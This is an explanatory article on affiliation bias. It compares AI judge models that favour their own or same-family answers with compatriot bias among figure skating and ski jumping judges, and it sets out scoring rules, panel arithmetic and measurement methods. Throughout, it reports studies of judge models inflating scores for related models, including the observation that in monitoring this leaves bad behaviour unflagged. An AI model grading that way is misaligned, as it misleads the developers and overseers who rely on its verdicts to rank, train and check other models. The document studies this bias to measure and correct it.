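# Self-preference and affiliation bias when AI models grade AI models, compared with bias in sports judging

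## How sports panels and judge models turn opinions into scores

A judge model, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), is a language model used to grade written answers. The candidate is the answer being graded, or the model that wrote it. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Developers and researchers now use AI to do much of the grading of AI output, so this tendency matters well beyond any single test. Family preference is a judge model's tendency to favor answers from other models of the same developer or lineage.

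Judged sports have an older version of the problem. Time doesn't decide a figure skating contest, so a panel of experts scores each performance, and some of those experts usually come from the same countries as the skaters. A judge shows nationalistic bias by scoring compatriots' performances higher than the other judges do. Self-preference, family preference and nationalistic bias are all forms of affiliation bias, in which a human or model judge favours candidates it has a connection with.

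To reduce bias, sports bodies have enlarged panels, thrown out extreme marks, hidden who gave which mark, kept some judges away from some athletes and audited the rest. Some of these remedies work by arithmetic, which applies to a machine's marks as well as a person's. Others work by changing what a human judge dares to do, and it is unclear whether a language model would respond to those at all.

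### How a panel marks a performance

Ski jumping has the simplest rule. Jumpers earn points for distance and style. Under FIS's *International Competition Rules* (2024), the rulebook of the International Ski and Snowboard Federation, five judges watch each jump and deduct points for faults in the flight, the landing and the outrun. The style score is the sum of the three marks left after dropping the highest and lowest. If the marks are 17.5, 18, 18, 18.5 and 19.5, the jumper gets 18 + 18 + 18.5 = 54.5 style points out of a possible 60. Style counts for a lot, since a jump that just reaches the hill's reference distance also earns 60 points. The judges must mark independently and may not carry anything they could use to communicate with other people.

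Averaging the remaining marks instead of adding them gives a trimmed mean, which figure skating uses. According to the International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, a technical panel first identifies each jump, spin or lift, and each has a base value that experts set in advance. Up to nine judges then grade the element's quality from −5 to +5, and the trimmed mean of their grades raises or lowers its value. The judges also mark the whole programme from 0.25 to 10 for each of three components: composition, presentation and skating skills. Marks are trimmed separately for every element and component, so a judge whose mark is dropped on one lift may still have a mark counted on the next.

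The rule for combining marks can decide a medal. In ice dance at the 2026 Winter Olympics, the French couple Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates. The official result sheet for the free dance, the ISU's *Ice Dance*, lists the French at 135.64 and the Americans at 134.67, less than a point apart. Yet five of the nine judges had favoured the Americans, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chock and Bates say their near perfect skate felt like a win* (2026). The French judge scored the French couple nearly eight points higher than the Americans, and the Associated Press reported that the Americans would have won gold without her marks.

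A trimmed mean takes into account how strongly a judge prefers one skater over another. The majority rule that figure skating used until the early 2000s counted only which skater each judge preferred. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption* (Zitzewitz, 2012) explains that under this rule, a skater ranked first by five of nine judges won even if the other four ranked that skater last. By a majority count, the Americans would have come out ahead in the free dance. None of this proves that the French judge was biased, since a judge can honestly see two dances very differently from her colleagues. The ISU replied that a range of scores within a panel is normal and that it had full confidence in these scores.

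### How a language model grades

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It writes by repeating this prediction. Further training makes it respond usefully to questions and instructions.

A written prompt is enough to turn such a model into a judge. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, gives it a question and an answer, lists the criteria (helpfulness, accuracy and clarity), and asks for some reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. The criteria can be changed by rewriting the prompt. However, *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that the verdict may shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, or randomness in how the model picks its words. The alternative is a reward model, which learns from past preferences to score answers.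 It usually gives no explanation, and its criteria come from its training data.

A judge model's verdict can be a score, a choice between two answers, or a ranking of several. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how to clean a showerhead very easily. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a plastic bag of white vinegar around it. Claude's answer added a caution about the finish, and Kimi's added an optional scrub with a toothbrush.

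In the first format, which the technical literature calls pointwise judging, a judge gives each answer or performance a score. Yang and colleagues had two judge models mark each answer from 0 to 10, in quarter-point steps, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Claude's answer 9.5 and Kimi's 9.75. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave both 9.0. The averages were 9.25 and 9.375, and the researchers treated the two answers as equally good. Judges in ski jumping and present-day figure skating also mark each performance on a fixed scale.

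In pairwise judging, the judge model receives both answers in one prompt, labelled A and B, and picks the better one. Some prompts also allow a tie. If this prompt does not, GPT-5 has to pick a winner between two answers it scored identically. A preference for one author that is too slight to change a score by a quarter point could then decide the verdict.

In listwise judging, the judge model ranks the answers in order. Suppose a third answer recommends wiping the showerhead with a damp cloth. If Gemini's ranking followed its scores, Kimi's answer would come first, Claude's second and the damp-cloth answer third. The ranking would not show whether the damp-cloth answer was nearly as good as the others or useless, and it would put Kimi's answer a full place above Claude's even though the two are practically the same.

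Judgments in one format can be converted to another. Sorting scores yields a ranking, and so does a vote or a tournament over many pairwise choices, a method that *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes. Eight answers need eight scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, or 56 if each pair has to appear in both orders. But *EvoRS* (2026) finds that pairwise judging is often more stable than absolute scoring when the candidates differ only subtly. A teacher's grade, however, has to mean something without another essay to compare it with, so *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats single scores as the natural format for rubric-based grading and educational feedback.

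One experiment can use all three formats. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians and then judge all the answers. For every question, each judge scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst with no ties. Each ranking also implied seven head-to-head results between the judge's own answer and the others. The ranking did not have to follow the scores, so a judge could be biased in one format but not in another.

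### What the verdicts are for

Judges' marks in sport determine who gets the medal, whereas a judge model's verdicts can be used for several purposes, mainly because they are cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to score 2,000 answers in their study, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

The most visible use of judge models is ranking other models. In two well-known tests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), a judge model compares pairs of answers, and the results show how often each candidate wins. According to a review cited by Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medicine, so one company's models often grade its competitors' models as well as its own.

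Developers also use verdicts to filter training data. A model writes many answers, a judge model scores them, and only the better ones go into the material from which the next model learns. Verdicts can also enter training directly. In reinforcement learning a model produces an answer, receives a number as its reward, and undergoes a small adjustment that makes high-reward answers more likely in future. In one set-up in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* the reward for a response *y* to an instruction *x* is simply the score that the judge model assigns:

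$$r(x,y) = LM_{\phi}(x,y)$$

When a judge model's scores are used to train another model, any favouritism in them shapes what that model learns to produce. A skating judge's bias can deprive a skater of a medal, but it influences how future skaters perform less directly, if at all.

The last job of a judge model is to read another model's output, or a record of its actions, and flag whatever looks harmful, false or against the rules. Yang and colleagues mention content moderation and quality assurance among the existing uses. Leniency towards a related model does harm here by leaving bad behaviour unflagged. Automated oversight is the general term for using models to check, score or train other models in place of human review.

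### Who counts as affiliated

Nationality is the obvious tie between a judge and an athlete, but the national federation matters too. Zitzewitz reports that in figure skating, the organiser of an event chooses which countries supply judges, and those countries' federations choose the people. A judge may therefore come from the same country as a skater and also have been chosen for the panel by that skater's federation.

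Figure skating and ski jumping both allow judges to score athletes from their own country. The free dance panel at the Grand Prix Final of December 2025, which the ISU's *Panel of Judges* lists by name and nation, included a French and an American judge, although the French and American couples were the main rivals there. Ski jumping requires the five judges at a World Cup event to include one from the host country. It does have a recusal rule, meaning one that keeps a judge from grading candidates it has ties to, but the rule covers only close family. A judge may not work at an event in which a parent, grandparent, child, sibling or spouse takes part.

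The closest tie between a judge model and an answer is identity, meaning that the judge wrote the answer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two looser ties, family and inheritance. Models of the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, typically share a basic design and much of their original training text. Inheritance means that a developer built one model from another, either by training the existing model further or by training a new one on text the older one wrote. The study by Ansari and colleagues includes both identity and family ties, since its eight models come in pairs from four developers. Each judge ranked one answer of its own, one from its sibling and six from other developers' models.

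A judge model can favor models trained on its answers. Suppose a developer trains a small model on answers that GPT-4o wrote, then uses GPT-4o to judge the small model against a competitor. The small model has picked up GPT-4o's habits of style, format and wording, and GPT-4o may reward them. Li and colleagues call the resulting score inflation preference leakage. GPT-4o isn't grading its own answers in this case, and the two models may have different names and owners.

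The skating panel list and the ski jumping results list both print each judge's country. Most AI developers do not disclose what they trained their models on, and Li and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure from the outside how much one model has learned from another. An organiser can easily keep a judge model from scoring models by the same developer, but excluding models that share its training data would require information about their training that outsiders lack for most models.

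### Two things called anonymity

Writers on judging use "anonymous" to mean either secret marks, where the public cannot see which judge gave which mark, or blind judging, where the judge does not know who produced the work.

Figure skating adopted secret marks after a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics. In Zitzewitz's account, the ISU argued that judges whose marks nobody could trace would be freer of outside pressure and could quietly break a corrupt bargain. Opponents answered that outsiders would lose their means of catching a biased judge, because the most direct check is to compare different judges' marks for the same performance. Both arguments depend on the judge being a person who knows who is watching. A judge model works only from its prompt, so unless the prompt mentions publicity, secrecy alone cannot change the verdict, though it can still stop others from checking it.

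Blind judging is close to impossible in skating, because the judges can see who is on the ice, but names are easy to remove from text. Ansari and colleagues removed the models' names from the answers and instructed the judges not to guess them, then repeated part of the test with every name showing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared unlabelled work with work labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. False labels make it possible to separate the effect of the judge's belief about who produced the work from the effect of the work itself. Removing a name leaves the author's style in place, so a blind judge model may still have clues to who wrote the answer.

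### Order and length

Two other biases of judge models are unrelated to affiliation but can easily be mistaken for bias that is. One is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If Kimi's showerhead answer always came first when Kimi was the judge, a preference for first answers would look like self-preference. Researchers deal with this by showing each pair of answers in both orders or by shuffling the answers. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the eight answers separately for each judge and question, then estimated how much each position changed an answer's rank and subtracted that amount.

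Length bias is a tendency to give longer answers higher marks even when the extra text adds nothing. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which long medical answers still scored well after the researchers had matched them with unrelated questions. Shuffling the answers doesn't remove this bias, because each answer stays the same length. A model that writes long answers and rewards length when it judges will give its own answers high marks regardless of who wrote them. It should be just as generous to long answers from other models, which gives researchers a way to distinguish length bias from self-preference.

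## Theory: what averaging, trimming and larger panels can remove

A judge may mark too high out of patriotism, self-preference or a liking for long answers. Whatever the reason, the rule for combining the panel's marks determines how much of the excess reaches the final score. Suppose a performance deserves 80 out of 100, and five judges give it 79, 80, 80, 80 and 81. The mean, the trimmed mean (which leaves out the highest and lowest marks) and the median (the middle mark when they are ranked) are all 80.

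### One panel under three rules

Suppose a judge who would have given 80 is from the athlete's country and adds 5 points. The table shows the result when one, two or three of the judges on 80 do this. In the last row, all five judges mark 2 points too high.

| Case | Marks | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 79, 80, 80, 80, 81 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One judge adds 5 | 79, 80, 80, 81, 85 | 81 | 80.33 | 80 |
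| Two judges add 5 | 79, 80, 81, 85, 85 | 82 | 82 | 81 |
| Three judges add 5 | 79, 81, 85, 85, 85 | 83 | 83.67 | 85 |
| All five add 2 | 81, 82, 82, 82, 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

If one of *n* judges adds a bias *b*, the mean rises by *b/n*, here 5/5 = 1 point. On a nine-judge panel, the same bias would raise it by 0.56 points. A larger panel therefore dilutes one judge's bias, but only if the extra judges are neutral. When *m* judges add *b*, the mean rises by *mb/n*, so doubling the panel doesn't reduce the shift if the number of biased judges doubles too. Only the end of the scale limits *b*. On the five-judge panel, a judge who gave 100 instead of 80 would raise the mean by 4 points.

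The biased 85 raises the trimmed mean even though the rule drops it. In the unbiased panel, the rule dropped an honest 81 as the highest mark. With the 85 now the highest, the 81 is included in the average, so the three marks that count change from 80, 80, 80 to 80, 80, 81. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) explain this effect in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*.

A mark of 81, 85 or 100 produces the same trimmed mean of 80.33, so the judge can't push it any higher. In general, a lone judge can move the trimmed mean only within a band whose width is the gap between the other judges' highest and lowest marks, divided by *n* − 2. Here the others range from 79 to 81, so the band is 2/3 of a point wide. If they had given 70, 80, 80 and 90, it would be 6.67 points wide. Trimming therefore protects best when the honest judges agree, which is less likely where quality is hard to judge.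 Even a narrow band can matter in a contest as close as the 2026 Olympic ice dance.

In the example, the trimmed mean fails to remove the bias when two judges are allied, because it drops only one of their 85s. The other then makes up a third of the average instead of a fifth. With three allies, the trimmed mean is further off than the plain mean. The median can withstand more allies than the trimmed mean, but it is off by the full 5 points once they are a majority.

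No rule removes the shared bias in the last row. Adding 2 to every mark adds 2 to the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. The spread of the marks stays the same, so the panel looks just as reliable. If every athlete gets the extra 2 points, the ranking doesn't change. But the ranking can be wrong if all the judges favour the same candidates, as might happen if five models from one developer graded that developer's newest model against a competitor's.

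### Honest voting and the median

The table takes the marks as given, but a judge who knows the rule for combining them may choose a mark strategically. Economists have studied which rules give judges an incentive to do this.

The theory starts with Duncan Black, who in 1948 considered committees whose members have single-peaked preferences. In a judging panel, this would mean that each judge has a favourite final score and likes other scores less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the judges' favourites are 79, 80, 80, 81 and 85. Black showed that the median, 80, cannot lose a majority vote against any other number. The judges who want 79, 80 and 80 prefer 80 to 82, and the judges who want 80, 80, 81 and 85 prefer 80 to 78. The argument works for any odd-sized panel, because the median judge and everyone on one side of them always make a majority. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan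 Black*, notes that Black took honesty for granted, and quotes the assumption that a member "votes in accordance with his valuation".

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, dealt with dishonest voters. Suppose four judges have given 79, 80, 81 and 85, and the fifth has yet to mark. Under the median, the fifth judge's mark becomes the final score if it is from 80 to 81, while a lower mark gives 80 and a higher one gives 81. A judge who wants a final score of 85 gets 81 by marking 85, and no other mark gets closer. A judge who wants 80 gets it by marking 80. Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning that no other mark ever gives the judge a better result, whatever the other judges do.

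Under the mean, by contrast, the fifth judge has to mark 100 to bring the final score to 85. A neutral judge who wants 80 has to mark 75 to cancel out the colleague's 85, so fair-minded judges also have an incentive to distort their marks. According to Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, if everyone acts on this incentive and no two voters want the same outcome, all but at most one end up at the extremes of the scale.

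The trimmed mean lies between the two. If the neutral fifth judge gives an honest 80, the final score is 80.33, while a dishonest 79 makes it exactly 80. Moulin proved that among rules that treat all voters alike and never pick a result that everyone would swap for another, only the median and its variants are proof against dishonest voting. The variants add some fixed ballots to the real ones before finding the middle. The trimmed mean of five marks is not one of these rules, so some temptation to vote dishonestly remains.

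In Moulin's theorem, an honest sports judge reports the final score they want, which may differ from the quality they saw. A patriotic judge who wants a compatriot to get 85, and marks 85, is honest in this sense. Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate to 100, but it doesn't remove the bias in the score the judge wants.

Single-peakedness is also a strong assumption, because it requires the judge to care only about where one number lands on one line, and judges often care about more. In the 2002 Olympic scandal, the French judge first indicated that her federation had pressed her to support a Russian pair in return for a vote for a French ice dance couple, though Zitzewitz notes that she later recanted. Such a bargain covers two contests, and Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's conclusion does not extend to choices that differ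 in more than one dimension. According to Vannucci (2019), in *Anti-Exchange and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness*, a rule that no single voter can manipulate is also safe from coalitions under some kinds of single-peaked preferences, but under others coalitions can manipulate even the median.

People may not vote honestly even when honesty is their best strategy. If all five judges mark 90, none of them can change the median alone, even if all five want 80. Puppe and Rollmann tested the theory by having groups of five people divide a budget among three projects, under either the mean or a version of the median adjusted so that the shares added up. Under the mean, people exaggerated about as predicted when the best strategy was easy to see. Under the median rule, voters in the middle position mostly voted honestly. The others often didn't, though their votes were frequently no worse for them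 than honest ones. Honest votes were still more common than under the mean.

This is only rough evidence about judging, because the participants were supposed to want different things. Krumer and colleagues object that judges on a panel, by contrast, are supposed to apply the same standards to the same performance.

### The case against heavy trimming

Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, argues against using the median everywhere, even though it resists both lone outliers and exaggeration. He concludes from ski jumping and figure skating records that both sports trim too many scores, especially figure skating.

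Part of his argument is that trimming scores or taking the median discards information. If all five judges are honest and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the trimmed mean is about as precise as a plain average of 4.4 judges, and the median is about as precise as an average of 3.5.

The loss is worse when the outlying judge knows something the others don't. Suppose four judges give 80, but the fifth had a better angle, saw a hand touch the snow, and gives 70. The mean falls to 78, while the trimmed mean and the median stay at 80. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* (2006), Zitzewitz compares this with a promotion committee that ignores the strong opinion of the one manager who has worked closely with the employee.

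He also argues that extreme trimming may make vote trading easier. Under skating's old majority rule, a deal needed only five of the nine judges, and in 2002 five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put the Russian pair first. A deal among a majority is much safer for vote traders under the median than under the mean. In the table's example, once three of the five judges have added 5, the median stays at 85 even if the other two mark zero. Under the mean, those two could bring the score back to 80 by each marking 7.5 points lower.

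The information argument is close to plain arithmetic, but the vote-trading argument is less certain. Skating and ski jumping also differed in who chose the judges, national federations in skating and a central body in ski jumping, so we can't tell from their records how much of skating's vote trading came from the scoring rule.

Discarding a good judge model's unusual verdict wastes information, just as it does with a human judge. Models that receive separate prompts and can't exchange messages can't collude, but they may share a preference, and three models with the same preference move the median just as three colluding judges would.

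Zitzewitz would rather keep the biased opinion and correct it. If a judge's record shows a habit of adding 5 for compatriots, the organiser can subtract 5, which restores the mean in the example to 80 without discarding any judge's mark. This works only if someone has measured the habit accurately, and a human judge who learns of the correction may start adding 10.

### How much a larger panel adds

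The usual reason for adding judges to a panel is that their mistakes should cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave this idea its classic form in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a panel that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the panel grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

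The gains are large when the conditions hold. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with five judges and 90% of the time with nine.

When each judge does worse than chance, however, the same arithmetic makes larger panels less accurate. Suppose a fluent but wrong answer fools most judges, so that each has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. A majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and a majority of nine 27%. A panel that is competent overall may still fail in this way on a particular kind of question. This could happen when judge models compare an answer from a related model with a slightly better one from an unrelated model.

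Independence is the harder condition to meet. Ski jumping's ban on communication between judges only stops them from influencing each other directly. Common causes can still link their votes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Judges may see the same misleading evidence, learn the same methods, or work in the same noise and heat. Judge models that never see each other's verdicts may still have learned from much of the same text.

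A short calculation shows what this costs. Let each of *k* judges give the true quality plus an error. Assume that the errors average zero and have the same variance σ², a measure of their typical size, and let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors. When *r* is 0, one judge's error gives no clue to another's. When it is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the panel's average error combines *k* terms for the individual judges with *k*(*k* − 1) terms for the pairs, counting each pair in both orders:

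$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

An average of *m* fully independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent judges would be as precise as this panel:

$$m=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965, and applies it to judge models. If *r* is 0.25, five judges are worth 2.5 independent ones, nine are worth 3, and a hundred are worth 3.9. No panel can get past 4. As *k* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, and rewriting the variance shows why:

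$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=r\sigma^2+\frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{k}$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term, which comes from their private errors, but not the first, which comes from the error they share and doesn't depend on *k*. The resulting ceiling can be low in practice. Kohli measured an average correlation of about 0.39 among nine judge models, which implies a limit of about 2.6 independent votes.

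Adding a judge can make a panel worse. Four independent judges provide four independent votes. If the organiser adds an exact copy of one of them, *r* averages 0.1 over the ten pairs and the panel of five is equivalent to 5/1.4 = 3.57 independent votes, because one judge's errors now count double. Two versions of the same model on one panel may cause a milder form of this problem.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula compares raw errors correctly only when the judges' errors have equal variance. Otherwise, it describes an average of errors rescaled to the same size.

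The count also leaves out any bias that never varies. Five judges who mark every performance 2 points too high still count as five full votes if their errors around that bias are uncorrelated. A shared preference for some candidates over others does lower the count, because it makes the judges' errors rise and fall together. A high count doesn't mean a panel is good, since five independent judges can all be poor ones.

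### Effects on marks and effects on judges

A scoring rule can affect scores in two ways. Its mechanical effect is what it does to a given set of marks, as when the trimmed mean turns 79, 80, 80, 81 and 85 into 80.33. Its behavioural effect is how judges change their marks because they know the rule.

Anyone with the score sheets can calculate the mechanical effect by applying a different rule to the same numbers. Measuring the behavioural effect requires observing judges under both rules. Krumer and colleagues illustrate the difference with LIBOR, once the main benchmark for interest rates between banks, which used a trimmed mean of figures the banks submitted. A 2017 study by Eisl and colleagues recalculated LIBOR without trimming and found that manipulation would have moved it further. But without trimming, the banks might have submitted different figures.

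Trimming could change a judge's behaviour in either direction. A judge who wants to look impartial has a reason to give marks close to the others', since an official sheet may show that the panel threw out their mark, but one who cares more about helping a compatriot still gains a little by giving the highest mark. In freeski halfpipe, judges' bias towards compatriots seems to have shrunk after the sport introduced trimming, which suggests that reputation mattered there.

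Judges' caution about standing out can make their marks less informative. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, found that figure skating judges adjusted their scores to reach a certain level of agreement with the panel, and estimated that this removed at least 14% of the information in their marks. Close agreement between judges may therefore mean that they are adjusting to each other. Judges can also react to a colleague's bias instead of the rule. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, reports that ski jumping judges slightly lowered their marks when an athlete had a compatriot on the panel, whereas skating judges raised theirs.

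The mechanical effects are the same for judge models, but the behavioural effects occur only if something gives the model a reason to respond. As with secret marks, a judge model can't react to a trimming rule that its prompt doesn't mention. Training could supply a reason indirectly, since a model rewarded for agreeing with other judges might learn to avoid extreme marks. To test for a direct response, a researcher could have a model grade the same answers twice, telling it in only one of the prompts that the panel will discard the highest mark.

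## Measurement: telling favouritism from a deserved high score

A judge model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. Chae and colleagues compared the average scores that ten recent models gave to their own work and to other models' work. Kimi K2.6 gave its own work 4.88 and the rest 3.79. GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 higher than the rest, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Kimi's work may have been good and Grok's poor, which could explain their scores without any bias. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the two sets of work.

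Sports economists faced this problem first. If a French judge gives French skaters higher marks than other skaters, the French skaters may just be better. To test for favouritism, researchers can compare different judges' marks for the same performance, or the same athlete's scores under different panels.

### One performance, several judges

Suppose four judges give a performance 80 and a fifth judge, from the athlete's country, gives it 85. In this same-item comparison, the quality of the performance can't explain the gap because all five judges watched the same one. But the fifth judge might be generous to everyone, so researchers also subtract each judge's usual leniency.

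Krumer and colleagues did this for freeski halfpipe. Their regression has a separate term for every run, which accounts for how good the run was, and one for every judge in every season, which accounts for how strict that judge was that year. It then estimates how many extra points judges give compatriots, which averaged 0.365 before the sport introduced trimming. The main measure in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues works the same way. It compares the rank a judge model gives its own answer with the average rank the other judges give that answer.

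Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, point out that such comparisons need no further controls for quality. But these comparisons can miss part of what an athlete gains. Suppose a skater deserves 80 from a panel of nine. Her compatriot gives her 85, and the other eight give her 81, out of courtesy or as part of a deal. The compatriot's score is 4 points above the others, which on its own would raise the panel's average by 4/9 = 0.44, but the average has risen by 1.44. Zitzewitz objects that earlier research on skating subtracts the other judges' generosity when it should add it.

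Skating's secret marks also ruled out same-item comparisons from 2002 until 2016.

### One athlete, several panels

Zitzewitz needed a method that worked without individual marks and counted the compatriot-judge effect as a whole. He compared each skater's scores at events with a compatriot on the panel and at events without one:

$$s_{crp}=b\cdot j_{cr}+a_c+n_r+e_{crp}$$

- *s* is the score that competitor *c* received for performance *p* in round *r*.
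- *j* is 1 if the panel for that round included a judge from the competitor's country, and 0 if it didn't.
- *b* is the number of points that having such a judge is worth. This is what the regression estimates.
- *a* is the athlete effect, the competitor's average quality over all their performances. It prevents a country with good skaters and many judges from looking like a country with biased judges.
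- *n* is the round effect, which captures how generous the scoring was in that round. It also absorbs everything else that was the same for all competitors there, such as the date, the venue and the discipline.
- *e* is the error, meaning whatever made this performance better or worse than usual.

If a skater averages 81 with a compatriot on the panel and 80 without, the raw difference is 1 point. If judges also scored everyone half a point higher in the rounds with a compatriot, the round effect accounts for that half point and *b* is 0.5.

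The method assumes that a skater doesn't skate better when a compatriot is judging. This could easily be false, because people may skate better at home, and host federations tend to pick judges from their own country. Zitzewitz added controls for competing in the home country or region, and the estimates fell by only about 10%. He also used only competitions in which the panel changed between rounds, so that each skater was compared with themselves within a few days. The estimates became less precise but did not change significantly.

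His most convincing check used parts of the score that the judges don't decide. If skaters performed better in front of compatriots, they should have earned higher base values or fewer deductions for falls. They did neither, and the effect appeared only in the judges' subjective marks. He also tested whether skaters scored higher when they shared an initial with a judge, and they didn't once he accounted for nationality.

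Liu and Shen are more sceptical of comparisons across panels. Skaters tend to reach the Grand Prix Final in a good season, and the ISU gives priority there to judges from the finalists' federations, so skaters may be more likely to have a compatriot on the panel when they are in good form. Zitzewitz partly dealt with this by estimating a separate effect for each skater in each season, which raised most of his estimates slightly. When Liu and Shen controlled for start position, past placings and choreographer, they found much weaker evidence that judges favour their colleagues' compatriots.

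They also point out that the estimate of *b* is a weighted average of the effects at many competitions, and that some of the weights can be negative where almost every skater has a compatriot on the panel. A larger bias at a competition with a negative weight could then lower the overall estimate. The problem nearly disappears in competitions where the ISU draws the panel at random.

### Rows and columns

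Same-item comparisons are much easier with judge models, because a researcher can have every judge grade every answer. But the researcher can still make the wrong comparison. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens and how to correct it.

The researchers studied four families of open-weight models from 2024, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders. Four families make six pairs, so there were 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measured family preference. The researchers dropped a fifth family, Falcon, under rules they had set in advance, because its judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time.

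A candidate scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge family *j* gave candidate family *c*. The sixteen values form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. Each value is a sum of four parts:

$$P(j,c)=\mu+a_j+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is the judge's general generosity, *b* is the candidate's strength, and γ is the interaction, or the extra support this judge gives this particular candidate. Family preference is the interaction when judge and candidate belong to the same family. The candidate effects sum to zero, and so do the interactions along every row and down every column. In pairwise judging, a judge can't be generous to everyone, because one answer's win is another's loss. Every judge's average support is therefore 0.5, so μ is 0.5 and *a*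 is zero.

The obvious way to test family *f* for bias is to look along its judge's row, comparing the support it gives its own family with the average it gives the other three. Because the effects sum to zero, the other three candidates' strengths average −*b*/3, and their interactions average −γ/3. Subtracting these gives:

$$P(f,f)-\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)=\tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$$

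The candidate's strength is still in the result, so a family that writes good answers looks biased. The alternative is to go down the column, comparing the support that family *f* gets from its own judge with the average it gets from the other three judges. The candidate's strength is the same in every cell of the column, so it cancels:

$$P(f,f)-\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

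Qwen's and Yi's judges have the same column gap, although their row gaps make Qwen's look strongly biased and Yi's perfectly fair. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a row gap of 0.160. The other judges also scored Qwen's answers highly, at 0.544, so the column gap is only 0.076. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a row gap of −0.004. The other judges gave Yi's answers just 0.421, so Yi's column gap is also 0.076.

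| Family | Support from its own judge | Row gap | Part due to candidate strength | Column gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.160 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.058 | −0.026 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | −0.004 | −0.080 | 0.076 |

The row gaps have a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength, compared with −0.24 for the column gaps. The two methods give the same average across all four families because the candidate effects sum to zero. That average is a lift of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The row method therefore gives the correct overall lift but attributes it to the wrong families.

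### How solid the 6.7 points are

Judges from the same family as a model might be noticing real quality in its answers that other judges miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people with graduate training in language processing compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.370, or about 45% higher odds of winning. If quality explained the extra support, adding the human verdicts to the regression should have shrunk this coefficient, but it rose slightly, to 0.382. However, the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the 400 pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

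Familiarity explains more of the same-family coefficient. Because language models work by predicting words, the researchers could measure how predictable each answer was to each judge. The typical probability of each word or word fragment was about 0.50 for answers from the judge's own family and 0.25 for other answers. When the regression controlled for this, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. This does not mean that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because predictable text might also be better, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons.

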